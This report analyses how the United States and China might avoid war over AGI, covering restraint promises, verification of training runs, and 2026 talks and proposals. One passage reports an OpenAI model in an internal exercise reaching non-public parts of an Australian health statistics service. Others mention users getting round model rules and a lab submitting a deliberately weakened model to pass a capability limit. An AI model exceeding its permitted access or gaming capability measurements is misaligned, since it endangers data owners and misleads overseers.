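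Rideout's weakness is the time it takes to build. China could watch the Americans harden their data centres and conclude that next year would be too late to attack. A government could reduce this danger by starting long before AGI seems close, when the rival is less afraid. But private companies own the American data centres, and Mueller expects them to resist giving up efficiency for protection they don't think they need.

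### Promising not to crush the loser

A rival that can't stop the American project may still fear it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the researchers Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could convince other governments that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. They point out that the United States would itself benefit from avoiding a war, in response to the complaint that such reassurance would be a concession to enemies. The United States accepted similar limits in the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning.

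A promise made today might be worth little later, for two reasons. Penalties that look severe now might not deter a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. The government that made the promise might also be replaced by a more aggressive one, or become more aggressive itself once it could dominate other countries.

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game in which the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100 and would lose 30 in reputation by breaking a public promise. It would make the promise, wait until it had the AI, then break its word for a net gain of 70. It would keep the promise only if breaking it meant losing at least 100. Even 30 may be too high an estimate, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments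 could do little to a country that dominated them.

Spending money now to prove good intentions works no better. An aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would pay just as readily, and after that it has no further reason to show restraint.

A deposit that the United States would lose by breaking its promise is more convincing. If it got the deposit back after five years, however, it could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest permanently keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But a deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial after an AI boom. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to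 surprise the host and the target of its attack at the same time.

Delaney also raised the possibility of building the promise into the technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. This would signal commitment to the promise but not guarantee it, because users often find ways around a model's rules, and anyone with the model's files can cheaply retrain it. China would also have to be sure that no secret model existed without the rule, and that the approved model would not help to build a successor without it. A model that refused to design weapons might still make a scientific discovery that somebody else could use to build one.

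The most speculative proposals in *Demonstrating Restraint* apply to weapons. An "active shield", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. It would have to detect attacks, so its owner could try to trigger it by faking one, and an enemy could try to disguise a real one. A missile that switched itself off over Chinese territory would be easier to trust, because it would only need to detect its own location. Neither would reassure China much if most American weapons had no such limits.

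A government could also arrange to be punished automatically if it struck first. For example, sensors that detected an American first strike might cut the power to American military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, because UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. However, an enemy could fake the evidence of a first strike and disarm a country that had done nothing. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the US government would accept such devices today.

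Changes to American law would be easier. Presidents have started limited military operations without asking Congress, and the Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran in 2025. Congress could require a president to consult it before any first strike, which would at least give opponents a chance to object. The law would need to cover attacks by machines, which might be over in an hour. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. Congress could also demand fuller reports on the Pentagon's most secret programmes when they use AI to develop weapons, though announcing this might convince China that such weapons were on the way.

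Any promise would also have to cover companies credibly. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power, so a promise that covered only the Pentagon might not convince them.

Even an imperfect promise could be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose China values being crushed at −100 and a war at −40. If war would certainly prevent it from being crushed, China should attack only if it sees more than a 40% chance of being crushed. Three things would have to be true for China to be crushed, and restraint only has to change China's estimate of the last one.

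| What China believes | Before | After American measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI can give a decisive advantage | 80% | 80% |
| If so, the United States will get it first | 90% | 90% |
| If so, the United States will use it to crush China | 70% | 50% |
| Chance of being crushed | 50% | 36% |

In this invented example, American measures prevent a war even though China still thinks the United States is as likely as not to abuse its power. If China were certain of the first two beliefs, the same measures would leave the chance at 50%, and it would attack. Promises therefore help most while leaders still doubt that AGI will be decisive.

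In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues for mutual restraint between the United States and China. The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its whole society more resilient, from power grids to disaster recovery. Mazarr calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". It is meant to ensure that each country could still retaliate after an attack, as nuclear powers could in the Cold War.

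Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. His case depends more on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, each side can watch how the other uses a small advantage before it has to worry about a large one. A country that gained a lead in cyberattacks and didn't use it to bully its rivals would give them some evidence of its intentions.

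If progress is sudden, there will be no such trial period, and a promise not to attack will be hardest to keep when it matters most. Mazarr's plan would still leave the United States with better protection and intelligence, which are useful whether or not progress is sudden. But continued American investment in AI under the plan could look to China's leaders much like racing.

### Checking what a rival has built

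Fear of a secret lead is harder to reduce, because an honest government can't easily prove that it isn't hiding one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspection is easy when military and civilian equipment look different, as most warships and cargo ships do. It is also tolerable when a technology is separate from everything else, because inspectors then learn little beyond what they came to check. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, for example, learn little about a country's tanks or other industries.

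Military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Inspectors would have to look closely at software and data to distinguish them, which would also reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would fail because governments would fear what inspections might reveal more than they wanted the agreement.

One proposal is an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or use isolated networks. Members could deny advanced military AI to countries that refused to follow the cartel's rules. There is a precedent in rocketry. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Their armed forces then moved missiles into underground silos, while their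 space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, which made the two easier to tell apart.

Such a cartel could help governments count each other's AI-enabled weapons. It would do less to reduce the fear of AGI, because watermarks on military drones don't help a government tell whether a civilian laboratory is months from a breakthrough. Vaynman and Volpe assume that no country will get far enough ahead for this to matter much, but a frightened leader would doubt that.

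*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more direct agreement, under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain amount of computation. Data centres would keep records that were hard to alter. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give warning without setting a limit, so both countries could continue to build more capable AI.

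It is hard to decide how much access is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. As Daley points out, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

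With AI, solving one of these problems may make another worse. Records detailed enough to reassure China might reveal how an American company trains its models. If the company blacks out the sensitive parts, China has more room for doubt, and opponents of the agreement in either country can demand more access. Better AI analysis would help inspectors catch violations, but also help them extract secrets from the same records. Chips that could prove how much work they had done without revealing the details would ease the conflict between verification and secrecy, but inspectors would still need to be sure they had found all the chips.

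A limit based on computation might also miss important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. An agreement that required governments to declare only runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered them. CNAS recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and what the best systems can do, which would catch more of these models.

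Daley's agreement also depends on the leading country wanting to give warning. If American leaders expect a small lead to become permanent, they gain by hiding it. Verification is therefore most likely to work between governments that already doubt the winner will take everything. Governments may have to become less afraid of losing before verification can work.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

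The AI talks that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in Beijing in May have begun. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The presidents then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

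China calls the arrangement an "AI Dialogue" and the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each country to warn the other quickly of any serious incident involving its models. He also expects the Americans to bring up pre-release safety checks and human authority over important decisions, neither of which appeared in China's summary. The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. As of 17 November, they had not announced a date for the round of talks due that month.

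An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government system, Beijing might have suspected American spies. If OpenAI had told Washington, a prompt call to Beijing could have explained what happened, but it would have helped only if Beijing believed the explanation. The channel would do little about a secret lead, because a laboratory can make great progress without having an incident to report.

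Regular talks could do more, but each side also uses them to learn about the other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks by saying they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

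On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). If the task force gives the president better estimates of Chinese progress, it could correct a false belief that China is secretly ahead. But its name could lead Chinese leaders to mistake it for a national programme to build superintelligence.

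Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and checks could reduce the fear that a rival is secretly ahead if the United States and China both accepted them. Human oversight would not reassure a government that fears the people controlling the AI.

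On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Such an agreement could weaken two of the dangerous beliefs. If nobody is allowed to build AI far beyond a certain level, there may be no winner strong enough to crush the rest. A shared measure would also show where each laboratory stood.

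OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts a three-word passage one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Laboratories can calculate perplexity with little computation, and they could compare models fairly if they all used the same text.

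Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A laboratory near the limit could submit a deliberately weakened model for testing. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. This training can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

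Exchanging figures is still a useful start, since a rival can at least check them against the models that companies release. But an agreement between American companies would not restrain Chinese ones, and neither government would learn from it what the other might be building in secret. Even honest measurements can do harm, because a laboratory that learns its lead is small may take fewer precautions, as the race models suggest.

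### Whether fast progress is safer than slow

Sarah Kreps proposes reducing fear by shortening the period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's nuclear plans and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In a 2025 volume with colleagues, she expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If that time passed in secrecy, states would have decades to misjudge each other.

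Kreps wants progress to be visible as well as fast. Rivals could see test results, the size of training runs and data centres' energy use, though governments would not have to publish their models. Once AGI arrived, it could help prevent wars by forecasting how other countries would respond to a blockade or sanctions. She imagines governments and companies running their own systems but sharing methods, so that rivals would at least begin a crisis with similar forecasts.

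One reason to slow down is that people make mistakes when they hurry. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Governments also need time, because the proposed chip technology that could enforce limits on AI might take several years to develop, and Washington and Beijing have not yet said publicly what counts as an incident. In the bargaining model, gradual change is also safer than a sudden leap.

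Reaching AGI sooner reduces the total risk of war only if it doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. Suppose reaching AGI takes ten years, with a 1% chance of war each year, or about 10% in total. Reaching it in four years would be safer only if the yearly chance stayed below about 2.5%.

Kreps's argument is somewhat weaker now than when she made it, because many people now expect AGI within a decade. Speeding up would therefore shorten the wait by less, and it would leave even less time to set up the inspections she wants. She also hopes that AGI will forecast crises, but that would help only after the most dangerous period is over. Mueller doubts that it would forecast them well, because decisions to go to war involve many factors and there are few past cases to learn from. A Chinese leader would also have little reason to trust an American AGI's prediction of what America would do.

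She does identify the main weakness in the case for slowing down. If two governments announced a slowdown that neither could verify, each would have years to wonder whether the other was cheating, which could be more frightening than an open race. But most of the benefit she describes comes from rivals being able to see each other's progress, and they can also do that when progress is slow. A slowdown that rivals can verify looks safer than a fast race. If they can't verify it, the two options are much closer in safety.

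### Whether to tell leaders how powerful AI may become

RAND found that leaders who expect AGI to be decisive are the most likely to attack, and Clark sees an uncomfortable dilemma in this. People who expect AGI to be decisive could explain this to their governments, which might make an attack more likely, or they could mostly keep quiet and hope that powerful AI itself creates stability when it arrives.

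One argument for staying silent about AGI is that leaders who doubt it will arrive have no reason to fight over it. If progress is gradual and its effects spread slowly, as Mazarr expects, leaders could adjust to AI without ever having a reason to panic.

Leaders who haven't been told about advanced AI can't protect their data centres, agree on inspections or decide in advance what they would do in a crisis. They may also find out anyway. Nobody has measured the probabilities, but suppose that if experts stay silent, there is a 50% chance that leaders suddenly become frightened of a rival's AI at a late stage, and a 10% chance that frightened leaders attack. The total risk of an attack is then 5%. If experts brief leaders early, the leaders will certainly be worried, but they will have had time to study alternatives to attacking. The briefing makes an attack less likely only if it cuts the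 chance that worried leaders attack from 10% to below 5%.

Officials, at least in Washington, can hardly avoid discussing superintelligence now that the White House has named its talks with China after it and the public alarm of September 2026 has reached tens of millions of people. But they can still choose what to tell leaders. Telling a president only that China will soon have a decisive weapon creates a motive to attack. A fuller briefing would also explain how uncertain the forecast is, why nuclear deterrence would probably survive, and how little an attack might delay China.

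Mueller accordingly advises a country that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival is nervous. He recognises that governments have little influence on this debate compared with AI companies. Playing AGI down is also dangerous. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, briefings that minimise it would leave a country unprepared for that threat.

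A government can't count on keeping such warnings from other countries either. American officials who want Congress to pay for protecting data centres will have to explain what they are afraid of, and Chinese officials can read the testimony.
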